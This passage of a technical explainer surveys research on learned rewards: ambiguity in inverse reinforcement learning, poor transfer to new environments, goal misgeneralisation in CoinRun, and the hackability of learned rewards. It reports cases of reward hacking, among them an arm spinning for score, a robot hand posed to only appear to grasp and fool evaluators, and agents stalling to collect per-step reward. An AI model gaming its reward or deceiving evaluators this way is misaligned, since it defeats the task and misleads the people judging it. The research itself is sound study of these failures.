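| (0.9, 0.8, 0.1) | 0.45 |
| (0, 1, 1) | 1 |

The distance also limits how much an agent can lose by trusting the wrong reward. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be a policy's expected returns under the two rewards. If an agent switches from $\pi_1$ to a policy $\pi_2$ that $R_2$ rates at least as highly, then

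$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \;\le\; U\,\big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\big)\, d(R_1,R_2)$$

where $U$ is a constant for the given environment. Skalse and Abate also prove a matching lower bound, so a large distance means that some such switch really is costly. Because the first step depends on the discount factor and on how the environment responds to actions (its dynamics), two rewards can be at distance 0 in one environment and far apart in another.

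### What happens when the environment changes

Suppose the robot can either jerk the sticky drawer or use a shelf, and using the shelf always gives a reward of 1.4. Oiling the drawer raises its chance of opening fully from 0.5 to 0.9. The table shows the average reward for jerking the drawer before and after oiling.

| Reward for fully open, half open | Jerk before oiling | Jerk after oiling | Best action after oiling |
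|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 1 | 1.8 | Jerk the drawer |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | Use the shelf |

Before the oiling, a demonstrator with either reward behaves the same way, preferring the shelf, so no number of recordings could show which reward is right. After the oiling, if the person's reward is (2, 0) but the algorithm has chosen (1, 1), the robot will keep using the shelf and earn 1.4 when it could have earned 1.8.

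Skalse and Abate prove that after any change in the dynamics, however small, two rewards that both fit some demonstrator's behaviour perfectly can be at the maximum distance of 1 from each other in the new environment. This is true even if the change affects only one state. The result holds for any behavioural model that redistribution does not affect, which includes all three standard ones.

The paper gives an example in which two candidate rewards become exact opposites. An agent walks on a slippery grid, and when it tries to move right, it is equally likely to land on the square directly to the right, the one above that, or the one below that. One reward gives 1 for each of these squares. The other gives −1 for the square directly to the right and 2 for each of the other two, so both rewards average 1. If the floor dries and the agent always lands where it aims, moving right earns 1 under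 the first reward and −1 under the second.

Small changes have the same effect because the candidate rewards include extreme ones. In the drawer example, a reward of 31 for a fully open drawer and −29 for a half-open one also averages 1 when the two outcomes are equally likely. If the chance of the drawer opening fully rises from 0.5 to 0.51, the average becomes 1.6, and the jerk has a higher average reward than the shelf.

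The distance of 1 is between two candidate rewards, not between the learned reward and the demonstrator's. But any reward the algorithm picks will be at least 0.5 from one of the two, and that one may be what the demonstrator wanted.

A change in the discount factor has the same consequence, as long as the choice of action affects what happens next in at least one state. Here the cause is potential shaping. In the handle example, the extra reward of 9 and the later loss of 10 cancelled because $\gamma$ was 0.9. If the robot trains with $\gamma = 0.8$, taking the handle and letting go a step later gives a net return of $9 - 0.8 \times 10 = 1$, and holding on forever gives 5. If opening the drawer gives a reward of only 1, the robot's best policy is to take the handle and never let go, even though the same reward produced sensible behaviour at the original discount factor.

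### When the demonstrator does not fit the model

So far we have assumed that the behavioural model is correct, but real people fit none of the three models exactly. Suppose the algorithm assumes model $f$, while the demonstrator, whose reward is $R^*$, actually behaves according to $g$. With enough data, the algorithm finds a reward $R_H$ for which $f(R_H) = g(R^*)$. $R_H$ explains the observed behaviour perfectly, but under the wrong model of the demonstrator.

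Some errors of this kind are harmless. The earlier fit to ten demonstrations made the middle drawer worth about 2.2 more than the top one, which is right if $\beta = 1$. If the person's $\beta$ is actually 2, the true difference is 1.1. Every learned reward is then twice as large as it should be, but the ranking of policies does not change.

Other errors change the order. Suppose the person aims for the middle drawer, but the arm's controls drift downwards, so the robot opens the middle drawer in 70% of demonstrations, the bottom one in 20% and the top one in 10%. The Boltzmann model then assigns the bottom drawer a higher reward than the top one, although the robot opened it more often only because of the drift. The middle drawer still gets the highest reward. Skalse and Abate determined exactly which errors each model is robust to if the environment stays the same.

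| Behavioural model | Errors that preserve the ranking of all policies | Errors that preserve the best policies |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational | A wrong temperature only | Any, if the demonstrator sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often |
| Maximum causal entropy | A wrong weight on the bonus for variety only | Some, with no simple description |
| Optimality | None | None |

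The Boltzmann model therefore tolerates more error than the middle column suggests, at least for a robot that can learn the best policy. But if the algorithm is even slightly wrong about the discount factor (how patient the demonstrator is) or the dynamics (how the person expects the drawer to respond), the learned reward cannot be guaranteed to be within a distance of 0.5 from the demonstrator's. Skalse and Abate point out that researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily. They also cite behavioural research suggesting that people do not discount by a constant factor, although all three models assume they do.

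In any model where behaviour varies smoothly with the reward, a small error in the observed behaviour, such as one caused by a limited number of recordings, can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. The proof relies on demonstrators who hardly care about the outcome. With $\beta = 1$, someone who values opening a drawer at 0.001 more than leaving it shut will open it 50.025% of the time, and someone with the opposite preference will open it 49.975% of the time. It would take millions of demonstrations to distinguish the two people reliably. This is less worrying than the result about discounting, since few people would demonstrate a task they are indifferent to.

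A wrong behavioural model can still fit the data well. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability is a maximum-entropy policy for some reward, so the model perfectly fits even the behaviour of the person with the drifting controls. A good fit is therefore no evidence that the recovered reward is the person's own.

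### Learning the behavioural model as well

If no simple model describes how people behave, an algorithm could try to learn the behavioural model along with the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018, as Skalse and Abate summarise it, that an algorithm cannot learn both from a single data set if all it has to go on is a preference for the simplest combination of the two.

The same demonstrations can fit different rewards if the assumed model of the person's behaviour changes too. A person who opens the middle drawer may want it open and act sensibly, or may want it shut and always do the opposite of what would help. Both explanations predict the same demonstrations. Preferring the simpler explanation does not help much, because "always choose the worst action" is about as short a rule as "always choose the best".

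The task may still be possible despite this result, because an algorithm can also use assumptions about people that do not come from the recordings, such as that they usually prefer the better of two options. But somebody has to supply these assumptions, and they can be wrong. In 2019, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tried learning the behavioural model and the reward in two separate steps, and ran into significant practical difficulties.

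Making the behavioural model more realistic by hand seems to help. Skalse and Abate cite 2021 experiments by Chan, Critch and Dragan in which a wrong model could cause large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the model became more accurate. The theorems rule out a general guarantee that a more accurate model will reduce these errors, but it still can in particular cases.

### How much of the problem can be avoided?

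Skalse and Abate argue that a rule for choosing among candidate rewards can reduce the worst-case distance by at most half, because some candidate always lies far from the chosen one. This limit applies even to a sensible algorithm, which would choose (1, 1) over a reward of 31 for an open drawer and −29 for a half-open one when both fit equally well. They add that the problem affects every possible demonstrator's reward, not just a few strange ones.

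The objection still has force, because the far-off candidates may be strange even when the chosen one is not. If both drawer rewards must lie between 0 and 2, raising the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.51 can only move the jerk's average to between 0.98 and 1.02. The jerk cannot overtake the shelf until the chance passes 0.7. Skalse and Abate themselves note that a learned reward may be accurate with high probability if the demonstrator's reward is likely to be simple and the algorithm looks for simple rewards. The theorems therefore show that nobody can guarantee successful transfer for all rewards, but not how often transfer fails. In the simulated houses described earlier, the rewards learned from demonstrations transferred to new houses imperfectly, but much better than a copied policy did.

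Those rewards came from demonstrations in many different houses, and variety of this kind is the most direct remedy for ambiguity. Suppose the person demonstrates the choice between jerk and shelf both before and after the oiling. If the Boltzmann model holds and the shelf is worth 1.4, the recordings show that the jerk is worth 1 at equal odds and 1.8 at odds of 0.9 to 0.1. Writing $x$ and $y$ for the rewards of a fully open and a half-open drawer gives two equations:

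$$0.5x + 0.5y = 1, \qquad 0.9x + 0.1y = 1.8$$

Their only solution is $x = 2$, $y = 0$. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) reports that two sufficiently different sets of dynamics can be enough to resolve the ambiguity in general. Demonstrations take a lot of effort to collect, while changing an object's weight or friction may be easy, so the algorithm chooses where the next demonstration takes place. It first cycles through all the available environments to get a rough estimate of the reward, then picks the environment whose demonstrations should reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. In the experiments, this method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods to learn an equally transferable reward.

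The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the expert's temperature (how randomly it acts) is known. When the expert departs from the assumed model, the method has an additional error proportional to how far the expert falls short of optimal behaviour. Another error remains, however much data is collected, if the robot ends up in an environment unlike any of those available for demonstrations. Varied environments can resolve ambiguity about the reward that a single environment leaves, but they do not correct a wrong model of the expert.

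*Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tran, Wan and colleagues, 2026) varies the demonstrators instead. It pools recordings of agents that have different rewards but share one environment, so an agent can miss some states as long as others visit them. This addresses gaps in the recordings more than ambiguity about the dynamics. Its guarantees for new environments also depend on all the rewards being combinations of a few shared components.

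Another remedy is to allow fewer kinds of reward. If the reward may depend on the state and the action but not on the outcome, redistribution by itself is impossible, and the theorem about changed dynamics no longer applies directly. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* notes that adversarial methods such as GAIL and AIRL generally leave the reward ambiguous unless one adds a strong assumption, such as that the reward depends only on the state.

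In the drawer example, however, even assuming that rewards depend only on the state does not remove the ambiguity. A designer can give the robot a reward of 2 when the drawer is fully open and 0 when it is half open, or a reward of 1 in either state. Both reward schemes satisfy the assumption, but the same ambiguity returns one step later. Skalse and Abate confirm that redistribution and potential shaping can still be combined when neither is possible alone, and conclude that such restrictions change little overall.

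A stricter limit, which allows only a single transition to earn a reward, also rules out potential shaping. Methods that infer a goal instead of a whole reward come close to this limit, since they only have to choose among possible goals. They are a good choice when the task is to reach one state. But if the person also cares about not scratching the cabinet, none of those goals is right, and a perfect fit to the demonstrations will not reveal this.

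Finally, a designer who only wants the robot to copy the demonstrator doesn't need the demonstrator's reward, because any reward that produces the right behaviour is good enough. GAIL's final reward can even be the same in every state. Skalse and Abate accept that imitation doesn't require the demonstrator's reward, and write mainly about the other use of inverse reinforcement learning, which is to find out what somebody wants. Imitation is enough as long as the robot works under the same conditions as the demonstrator and nobody expects it to do better. If the robot has a different arm, a different cabinet or a chance to improve on the demonstration, its designer needs the reward to be right about behaviour that nobody demonstrated.

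## How well do learned rewards carry over to new situations?

Even unlimited demonstrations in one environment can leave it unclear what the demonstrator would want in another. In practice, a reward model also learns from limited examples, and it may rely on any feature that accompanied success in them. In the earlier drawer example, that feature was the red handle, and the mistake becomes visible only when the handle is on another drawer.

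### High test accuracy, poor policies

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied this problem in rewards learned from comparisons. In this approach, someone looks at two rollouts, $A$ and $B$, and picks the better one. A network $r$ then learns to predict the choice from the total reward it gives each rollout:

$$P(B \text{ preferred}) = \frac{e^{r(B)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}}$$

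The researchers used three simulated tasks: a two-jointed arm touches a target, a robot feeds a person with a spoon, and a robot scratches a person's itch. They recorded 324 rollouts of an expert policy mixed with varying amounts of random action. Each task had a known true reward, so a program could choose the better rollout in each pair. They trained the network on all 52,326 possible pairs, tested it on pairs from 60 new rollouts, and trained a policy using the network's scores as the reward.

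| Task | Test pairs ranked correctly | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touch the target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed the person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch the itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The failure came from the learned reward, not the policy training. In all three tasks, the learned reward scored the poor policy above the good one. For touching the target, the poor policy scored 45.0 and the good one 3.4.

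The feeding task shows how this can happen despite high test accuracy. In most recordings, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The spoon's position can be written as its distance in front of the mouth in centimetres, so that −10 means 10 cm behind the mouth. A reward that rises as this number falls correctly ranks 10 above 30 and 0 above 10, but it also ranks −10 above 0. The test pairs came from the same kind of rollout as the training pairs, so they rarely included that last comparison. But the policy maximized the reward by moving the spoon towards the back of the person's head.

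The arm folded up and spun instead of touching the target. In the recordings, faster joint movement correlated with slightly higher true reward, so the reward network gave speed a small positive weight. Even with this small weight, the policy earned a large learned reward by spinning the arm much faster than in any recording.

Joint speed is a distractor feature, an input with no bearing on the true reward. The arm did better as Tien and colleagues removed more of these features from the network's input. Removing them did not help in the feeding task, because the misleading feature was the distance to the mouth, which is part of the true reward.

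Leaving out a relevant feature can be worse. In one feeding experiment, success fell from 97.3% to 4.0% when the reward model could not observe the food. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food, so only the reward model needed to observe it.

A learned reward with higher test accuracy was not reliably better. When a simulated labeller sometimes picked the wrong rollout, test accuracy stayed just as high, but the policy became far worse. Tien and colleagues also measured each reward's distance from the true one with EPIC, an earlier measure similar to STARC that compares rewards over a chosen set of states. A larger network's reward was closer to the true reward than a smaller network's on the training recordings (0.210 against 0.233), but farther from it on the states that the trained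 policies visited (0.707 against 0.598).

The researchers chose these tasks because the problem appeared in them, so the results can't be used to estimate how common it is. On a simulated running task, whose true reward depends mainly on speed, the reward learned from the largest data set correctly ranked the good policy higher. More data also helped with feeding, where success rose from 5.7% with 780 pairs to 60.3% with the full set.

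### A changed maze and a damaged robot

A learned reward can also depend too much on the demonstrator's environment. In the basic version of AIRL, the best-fitting reward for an action is the logarithm of how often the demonstrator takes it. If the demonstrator always passes a wall on the left, going left earns a high reward even after someone moves the wall.

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the paper that introduced AIRL, therefore split the learned function into two parts:

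$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

The terms with $h$ have the form of potential shaping, and can capture the part of the learned reward that guides the agent through the training environment. The designer keeps only $g$, which depends on the state alone, so it can reward being at the goal but not the action of going left.

The researchers tested whether learned rewards carry over by learning a reward in one environment and using it to train a new policy in another. In the first test, an agent had to go around the left side of a wall in the first environment and the right side in the second. In the second test, a simulated four-legged "ant" learned to run, and the researchers then shrank and disabled its two front legs. The table shows the average score over five runs, where higher is better.

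| What carried over to the new environment | Changed maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| AIRL reward that depends on the state only | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| AIRL reward that depends on state and action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| GAIL policy, with no new training | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| True reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |

In the maze, the state-only reward worked almost as well as the true one. The damaged ant trained on the state-only reward learned to turn to face forwards and crawl on its hind legs, but it scored less than half as much as an ant trained on the true reward. The other methods did not get the ant moving forwards at all.

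On a running task where the environment stayed the same, the restriction lowered AIRL's score from 1,840 to 892. The proof that $g$ matches the true reward, apart from a constant, also assumes that actions have predictable outcomes and that the true reward depends only on the state.

Later researchers had trouble with AIRL. *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) combined it with a learning algorithm that reuses old data. The learned reward carried over to the changed maze, though results varied widely, but a modified ant could not relearn to run using it. In *f-IRL*, Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020) found that their own version of AIRL did poorly on standard simulated movement tasks even after extensive tuning. The maze result is therefore better supported than the ant result.

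### Learning from videos of people

A designer can train a reward on more varied examples instead of restricting what it can depend on. Robot recordings usually come from a few laboratories, but videos of people show many rooms, objects and camera angles. *Learning Generalizable Robotic Reward Functions from "In-The-Wild" Human Videos* (Chen, Nair and Finn, 2021) trained a network called DVD to judge whether two videos show the same task. The training videos included both robot recordings and crowd-sourced clips of people doing things such as closing or pushing an object.

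To use DVD as a reward, a person supplies one video of somebody doing the task. A second network predicts what the robot's camera would see after each of many possible action sequences. DVD scores each predicted video against the supplied one, and the robot carries out the sequence with the highest score.

In simulated scenes with new colours, camera angles and object positions, adding human videos to DVD's training data raised success by about 20 percentage points on average. The prediction network had trained on data from the new scenes, so this was mainly a test of the reward. On three tasks new to DVD, adding clips of nine human activities to the robot recordings raised average success from 33% to 55%. The version trained only on robot recordings closed a drawer in 67% of attempts but turned a tap in 1%, perhaps because it favoured the same area of the table whatever the task.

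Chen and colleagues then moved a real robot from a scene with a filing cabinet to one with a toy kitchen. The table gives successes in 20 trials.

| Source of the reward | Close the kitchen door | Push a box to the left (new task) |
|---|---|---|
| None (random actions) | 5 | 5 |
| Robot recordings only | 5 | 6 |
| Robot recordings and 2 human activities | 7 | 7 |
| Robot recordings and 6 human activities | 13 | 14 |
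| Robot recordings and 12 human activities | 10 | 9 |

In the new scene, a reward learned without human videos was hardly better than no reward. With so few trials, the drop from 6 activities to 12 could be due to chance. Chen and colleagues also tested only coarse tasks that didn't need precise movements.

### New scenes and robots since 2025

Reward models built on VLMs draw on far more varied data, and they carry over to some extent. RoboReward, for instance, improved a real robot's policy on two tasks that were not in its training set. But Lee and colleagues describe the remaining gaps between robots and between scenes as large and uneven. Specifying the goal with an image or a demonstration instead of a sentence does not avoid the problem. Zhang and colleagues note that such goals can be sensitive to changes in viewpoint, robot body, object appearance and layout.

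*RoboScape-R* (2025) compared four kinds of reward on a successful rollout in an unfamiliar scene. A rule that read the simulator's variables still worked, and so did the paper's own reward, which came from a world model. A world model is a network trained on large amounts of data to predict what the robot will see next. A reward based on image similarity did worse, and a reward network trained only on the original scenes gave meaningless scores. The paper also gives an example of policies tested in an unfamiliar scene, where only the policy trained with the world model succeeded. The policy trained on the simulator rule failed, although the rule still gave sensible scores. These examples don't measure success rates, but they show that a reward can carry over to a new scene when the policy trained on it does not.

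### Left, right and the order of words

An instruction can also be new because it combines familiar words in a new way. "Put the cup to the left of the plate" and "put the plate to the left of the cup" contain the same words. A model that ignores word order (a "bag of words" model) gives both instructions the same score for any video.

Early vision-language models (VLMs) came close to ignoring word order. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) notes that even strong models did poorly on Winoground, a test of matching images to captions that use identical words in different orders. *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes similar results from ARO, a 2023 benchmark on which models were insensitive to word order and had difficulty linking objects to their attributes. This is likely because CLIP learns to pick out an image's caption from unrelated ones,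 which it can usually do from the words alone, regardless of their order. *Discarded or Unreachable?* (2026) cites a proof that this kind of training can produce a model that matches images and captions well but ignores such changes in word order. It also reports that left and right are the hardest spatial relation for these models.

The weakness was still present in tests from late 2026. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) found that, for spatial relations, none of the VLMs it tested kept more information than a bag of words. When the researchers swapped subject and object, as in "cat on mat" and "mat on cat", CLIP kept only a weak trace of which object was where. Even that may overstate its sensitivity to word order, because one version is usually more plausible than the other. Image encoders may be less of a problem, since *Readout Blindness* (2026) reports that they retain information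 about spatial direction that the models' scores don't reflect.

Robot instructions often involve movement, which causes further errors. *Referring Expressions as a Lens into Spatial Language Grounding in Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested whether models could draw a box around the object a phrase described. The models had low average accuracy on relations that involve motion and often failed to recognise negated relations, such as "not on the table".

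Much of this evidence comes from similarity scores and internal representations, so it doesn't show how often the largest current models confuse left and right when someone asks them about a robot video. Their high scores on robot benchmarks don't show this either, because those benchmarks average over many kinds of mistake.

### When the reward is right: CoinRun

A policy can fail in a new situation even if its reward is exactly right. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard example of this failure, called goal misgeneralisation. It uses CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and must avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. The agent trained on 100,000 levels, all with the coin at the far right. When the researchers moved the coin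 to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and tested the agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. The agent got the coin in 59.1% of them, but a program that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.5%, so most of the agent's successes were probably accidents. In one level, the agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin in view behind the agent.

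Langosco and colleagues also trained a value function, which estimates future reward, alongside the policy. Its estimates were wrong too, because they were high near the end of a level whether or not a coin was there. They were highest at the end wall, yet when the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran through it in all 114 cases. The policy had learned to go right and the value function had learned to assign high value to the wall, though the researchers had trained both on a reward for the coin.

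More varied training prevents many of these failures without changing the reward. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced them. Shah and colleagues found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere in the level. Armstrong and colleagues instead used their company's algorithm to generate two possible goals from unrewarded recordings of the new levels. After a person chose the right goal, the agent trained on it and got the coin 71.7% of the time.

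Scoring the bad behaviour with the training reward distinguishes this failure from the one in Tien and colleagues' experiments. An agent that runs past the coin to the wall gets 0 out of a possible 10, so the fault was in the policy. In their experiments the fault was in the reward, which gave the spinning arm a higher score than a policy that properly touched the target.

A high score does not prove that the policy is sound, however. A success classifier trained on the original CoinRun levels might have learned to recognise the end wall instead of the coin. Replacing the classifier with the correct reward would not be enough to fix the policy, because an agent trained on the correct reward in those levels also runs to the wall.

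## Which reward errors do the most harm?

In CoinRun, the reward was correct but the policy learned the wrong behavior. When the reward itself is wrong, the harm depends more on whether an agent can find and repeat an error than on how many errors there are. A classifier that misses many successes may only slow training, while one that always labels the same easily reached failure as a success can ruin it.

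### Nearly every learned reward is hackable

Skalse and colleagues define a pair of rewards as hackable if some change of policy raises the expected return under one and lowers it under the other. Let $J_L$ be a policy's expected return under the learned reward and $J_I$ its expected return under the intended one. The pair is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_L(\pi') > J_L(\pi) \quad\text{and}\quad J_I(\pi') < J_I(\pi)$$

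How much harm a reward error does depends on the environment and on which policies the agent can choose from. In one example, someone wants a robot to clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and values each room at 1. The robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If the learned reward ignores only the kitchen, the pair of true and learned rewards is unhackable, because a higher score never goes with fewer clean rooms. If it ignores the bedroom as well, cleaning only the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, so the pair is hackable.

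Unhackable pairs are much rarer when policies can act partly at random. In the earlier example, the learned reward is 0.9 for opening the middle drawer, 0.8 for the top one and 0.1 for opening nothing, while the intended rewards are 1, 0 and 0. This pair is unhackable if the robot must always do the same thing, because the learned reward only adds a preference between two equally worthless outcomes. It becomes hackable if the robot can mix its actions. Always opening the top drawer then earns more learned reward than opening the middle drawer half the time and nothing otherwise (0.8 versus 0.5), but less intended reward (0 versus 0.5).

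Skalse and colleagues prove that this is the general rule. If the agent can choose any policy, including random ones, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same return. This is because a policy's expected return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. Shifting a little probability from one action to another changes both returns in proportion to the shift. Unless all such shifts have the same relative worth under both rewards, some combination of shifts raises one return and lowers the other. The result still holds when the agent can choose only nearly optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones. If the agent can choose only from a finite list of policies, every reward has at least one unhackable partner that ranks the policies differently and doesn't give them all the same return. But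 a neural network can usually adjust its action probabilities by tiny amounts, so it isn't limited to a short list of policies.

Even trivial disagreements between the two rewards count under the theorem. Suppose one policy opens the middle drawer 98% of the time and nothing otherwise, and a second opens the middle drawer 97% of the time and the top one otherwise. The second policy scores higher under the learned reward, 0.897 to 0.884, but lower under the intended reward, 0.97 to 0.98. This makes the pair of rewards hackable, though few users would notice the difference between the policies.

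Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition is arguably too strict, because it also counts behaviour with a low learned reward and a high intended one. An agent is unlikely to come across such behaviour. Their example is a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. Their proofs cover only environments with finitely many states. Still, they conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable, and recommend using them to train a policy in a controlled setting and validating it before deployment. Since nearly all learned rewards are hackable under this definition, it can't be used to separate dangerous errors from harmless ones.

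### Why false positives usually cost more

Suppose a robot succeeds in 5% of its attempts early in training, and a success classifier accepts 90% of successes and 10% of failures. Out of 1,000 attempts, 50 succeed and the classifier accepts 45 of them. The other 950 fail, and the classifier accepts 95 of them. The robot receives a reward for 140 attempts, or 14%, and about 68% of the rewarded attempts are failures. The table shows what happens when one of the numbers changes.

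| True success rate | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | Attempts rewarded | Failures among the rewarded attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 10% | 14% | 68% |
| 5% | 100% | 10% | 14.5% | 66% |
| 5% | 90% | 1% | 5.5% | 17% |
| 50% | 90% | 10% | 50% | 10% |

Cutting the false-positive rate to 1% helps a great deal, while eliminating every false negative hardly helps because there are so few successes to miss. The last row also shows why a test set can make a classifier look better than it is. If half the test videos show successes, only 10% of the videos the classifier accepts are failures, but when a beginner starts to practise, most of the attempts it rewards would be failures.

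Even a reward that mostly goes to failures can train a good policy if its mistakes are random. Suppose each success has a 90% chance of being rewarded and each failure has a 10% chance. A policy with success rate $p$ then earns an average of $0.9p + 0.1(1-p) = 0.1 + 0.8p$. This rises with $p$, so the best policy is still the one that succeeds most often. The random rewards add noise, which slows learning, but they don't favour any particular failure.

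Suppose instead that the classifier accepts a failure whenever the robot opens the top drawer, which happens in a tenth of the failures at the start. Tests on the initial policy's rollouts would give the same 10% false-positive rate. But a robot that always opens the top drawer earns 1 per attempt, while one that always opens the middle drawer earns 0.9. Training therefore makes the mistake more common, pushing the false-positive rate from 10% towards 100%.

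Unlike false positives, false negatives become rarer as the robot learns, because it avoids the behavior that goes unrewarded. If the classifier misses every success in which the arm blocks the camera's view of the drawer, the robot learns to approach from another side.

A false negative can leave the final behaviour acceptable. Suppose the user would accept any opening between 50 and 60 mm, but the classifier rewards only 55 mm. A robot that learns to reach 55 mm still satisfies the user, and loses at most the time it takes to get there from the nearest acceptable opening. False negatives do serious harm when the classifier misses every kind of success the robot can reach, because the robot then has nothing to learn from, or when the only success the classifier recognises requires a dangerous or expensive method.

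### A hand that only appeared to grasp

The best-known systematic false positive came from human judgments. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes joint work with DeepMind that trained agents on rewards learned from people's comparisons of short video clips. One agent, the robot mentioned earlier, learned to place its hand between the camera and the object it was supposed to grasp, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

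The evaluators themselves mistook the failure for a success. A reward model could have predicted their choices perfectly and still rewarded the empty hand, and more comparisons from the same camera would have reinforced the mistake. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth. Current reward models also make systematic errors of their own. For example, Luo and colleagues saw wrong-object failures become more common during training.

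### Experiments with noisy rewards

Some experimental evidence supports the argument that false positives do more harm. In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) controlled the errors directly in *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which a character climbs ladders, collects keys and opens doors. The agent had to cross three rooms and leave through a particular door. It could also earn rewards for following a list of written instructions. A program computed these rewards from the game's internal coordinates, so the researchers knew exactly which were wrong.

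In one faulty version, the agent received a small reward for coming within a certain radius of each target. In another, it could collect the rewards in any order, even if it had skipped earlier instructions. Some agents also received an exploration bonus for visiting unfamiliar states. The table gives the share of runs that reached the exit and the area under the curve of total reward during training, which measures learning speed.

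| Additional rewards | Learning speed | Reached the exit |
|---|---|---|
| None | all failed | 0% |
| Correct instruction rewards | 0.287 | 100% |
| Exploration bonus | 0.550 | 100% |
| Exploration bonus and correct instruction rewards | 0.608 | 100% |
| Exploration bonus and rewards for coming near a target | 0.183 | 73.3% |
| Exploration bonus and rewards in any order | 0.051 | 16.7% |

Huang and colleagues treat the agent with only the exploration bonus as the extreme case of false negatives, since it never receives a reward for following an instruction. It learned slightly more slowly than the agent with correct rewards but always reached the exit. Both kinds of false positive did much more damage. However, this result depends on having another signal, since an agent with neither the exploration bonus nor instruction rewards never reached the exit (first row).

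The agent sometimes earned a reward for falling off a cliff, because a falling character could still be within the radius of a target. When instructions could be rewarded in any order, the agent kept pursuing the reward for the last one, walking to the door, although it couldn't open the door without the key. This error did harm even though completing all the instructions would still have earned the most reward, because it gave the agent an easy reward near the start, and further training failed to move the agent away from it.

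In a second experiment, the researchers either removed a percentage of the correct rewards or kept them all and added a one-off reward of 0.1 at wrong locations covering the same percentage of the map. Adding wrong rewards lowered the final score more than removing correct ones. The comparison is not quite even, because a map has many more locations than subgoals, so equal percentages can mean very different numbers of errors.

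Real reward models gave similar results. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on expert recordings and used its similarity scores as rewards. The models gave high scores to reversed recordings, to instructions with "do not" added, and to recordings of only the first half of a two-part task. In a grid world where the agent had to visit objects in a set order, an agent with no learned reward scored 24.9, while agents trained with the two versions of the learned reward scored 12.4 and 19.4. An agent with only an exploration bonus scored 55.5, and adding a learned reward reduced this to 17.3 or 30.9, depending on the version. These rewards also contained false negatives, so the test does not isolate the effect of false positives.

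An agent can perform poorly even when its reward model is highly accurate on held-out recordings. In Crafter, a survival game, one reward model had a reported precision of 98%, meaning that only 2% of the recordings it accepted were failures. (The F1 score reported beside it, which combines precision and recall, is more consistent with a precision of about 76%.) The agent trained with this model scored 10.8, compared with 16.8 for one trained without it. Huang and colleagues attribute the lower score to false positives in situations unlike the recordings. But they also found that their fixed list of instructions suited the game poorly because it did not cover what to do when zombies attack, so the reward model's errors may explain only part of the gap.

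Huang and colleagues also give a theoretical argument that treats the learned reward as an estimate of the future reward available from each state. If the estimates are suitably cautious, there is a limit on how much they can mislead the agent. A single overestimate can break the condition behind this limit, because the agent may move towards the overrated state and find more overrated states nearby. The argument compares worst-case guarantees, so it doesn't prove that a false positive always does more harm than a false negative. They also acknowledge that their tasks, where correct rewards are extremely rare, may exaggerate the harm.

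### Paying for progress at every step

A progress reward can cause trouble without misjudging a single frame. Suppose a robot has opened the drawer 90% of the way and receives its progress score as a reward at every step. With a discount factor of 0.99, holding the drawer there forever is worth

$$0.9 + 0.99 \times 0.9 + 0.99^2 \times 0.9 + \dots = \frac{0.9}{1-0.99} = 90$$

Finishing the task earns the robot a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The robot earns far more by never finishing and collecting 0.9 at each step, even though the score of 0.9 is accurate. A time limit reduces the total, but the robot still has an incentive to delay as long as at least two steps are left.

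In *Fiatlux*, a simulated test, a humanoid robot climbs a ladder and replaces a light bulb, which stays in its socket once the robot has put it there. *Fiatlux* (2026) explains that giving a reward at every step while the bulb is in place would encourage the robot to wait until time ran out instead of finishing the task and ending the episode.

One solution is to penalize each step, and another is to reward only changes in progress. The table compares the options for the robot at 90%, assuming it could finish in one more step.

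| Reward per step | Hover at 0.9 forever | Finish now |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | 90 | 1 |
| Progress minus 0.5 | 40 | 0.5 |
| Progress minus 1 | −10 | 0 |
| Change in progress | 0 | 0.1 |

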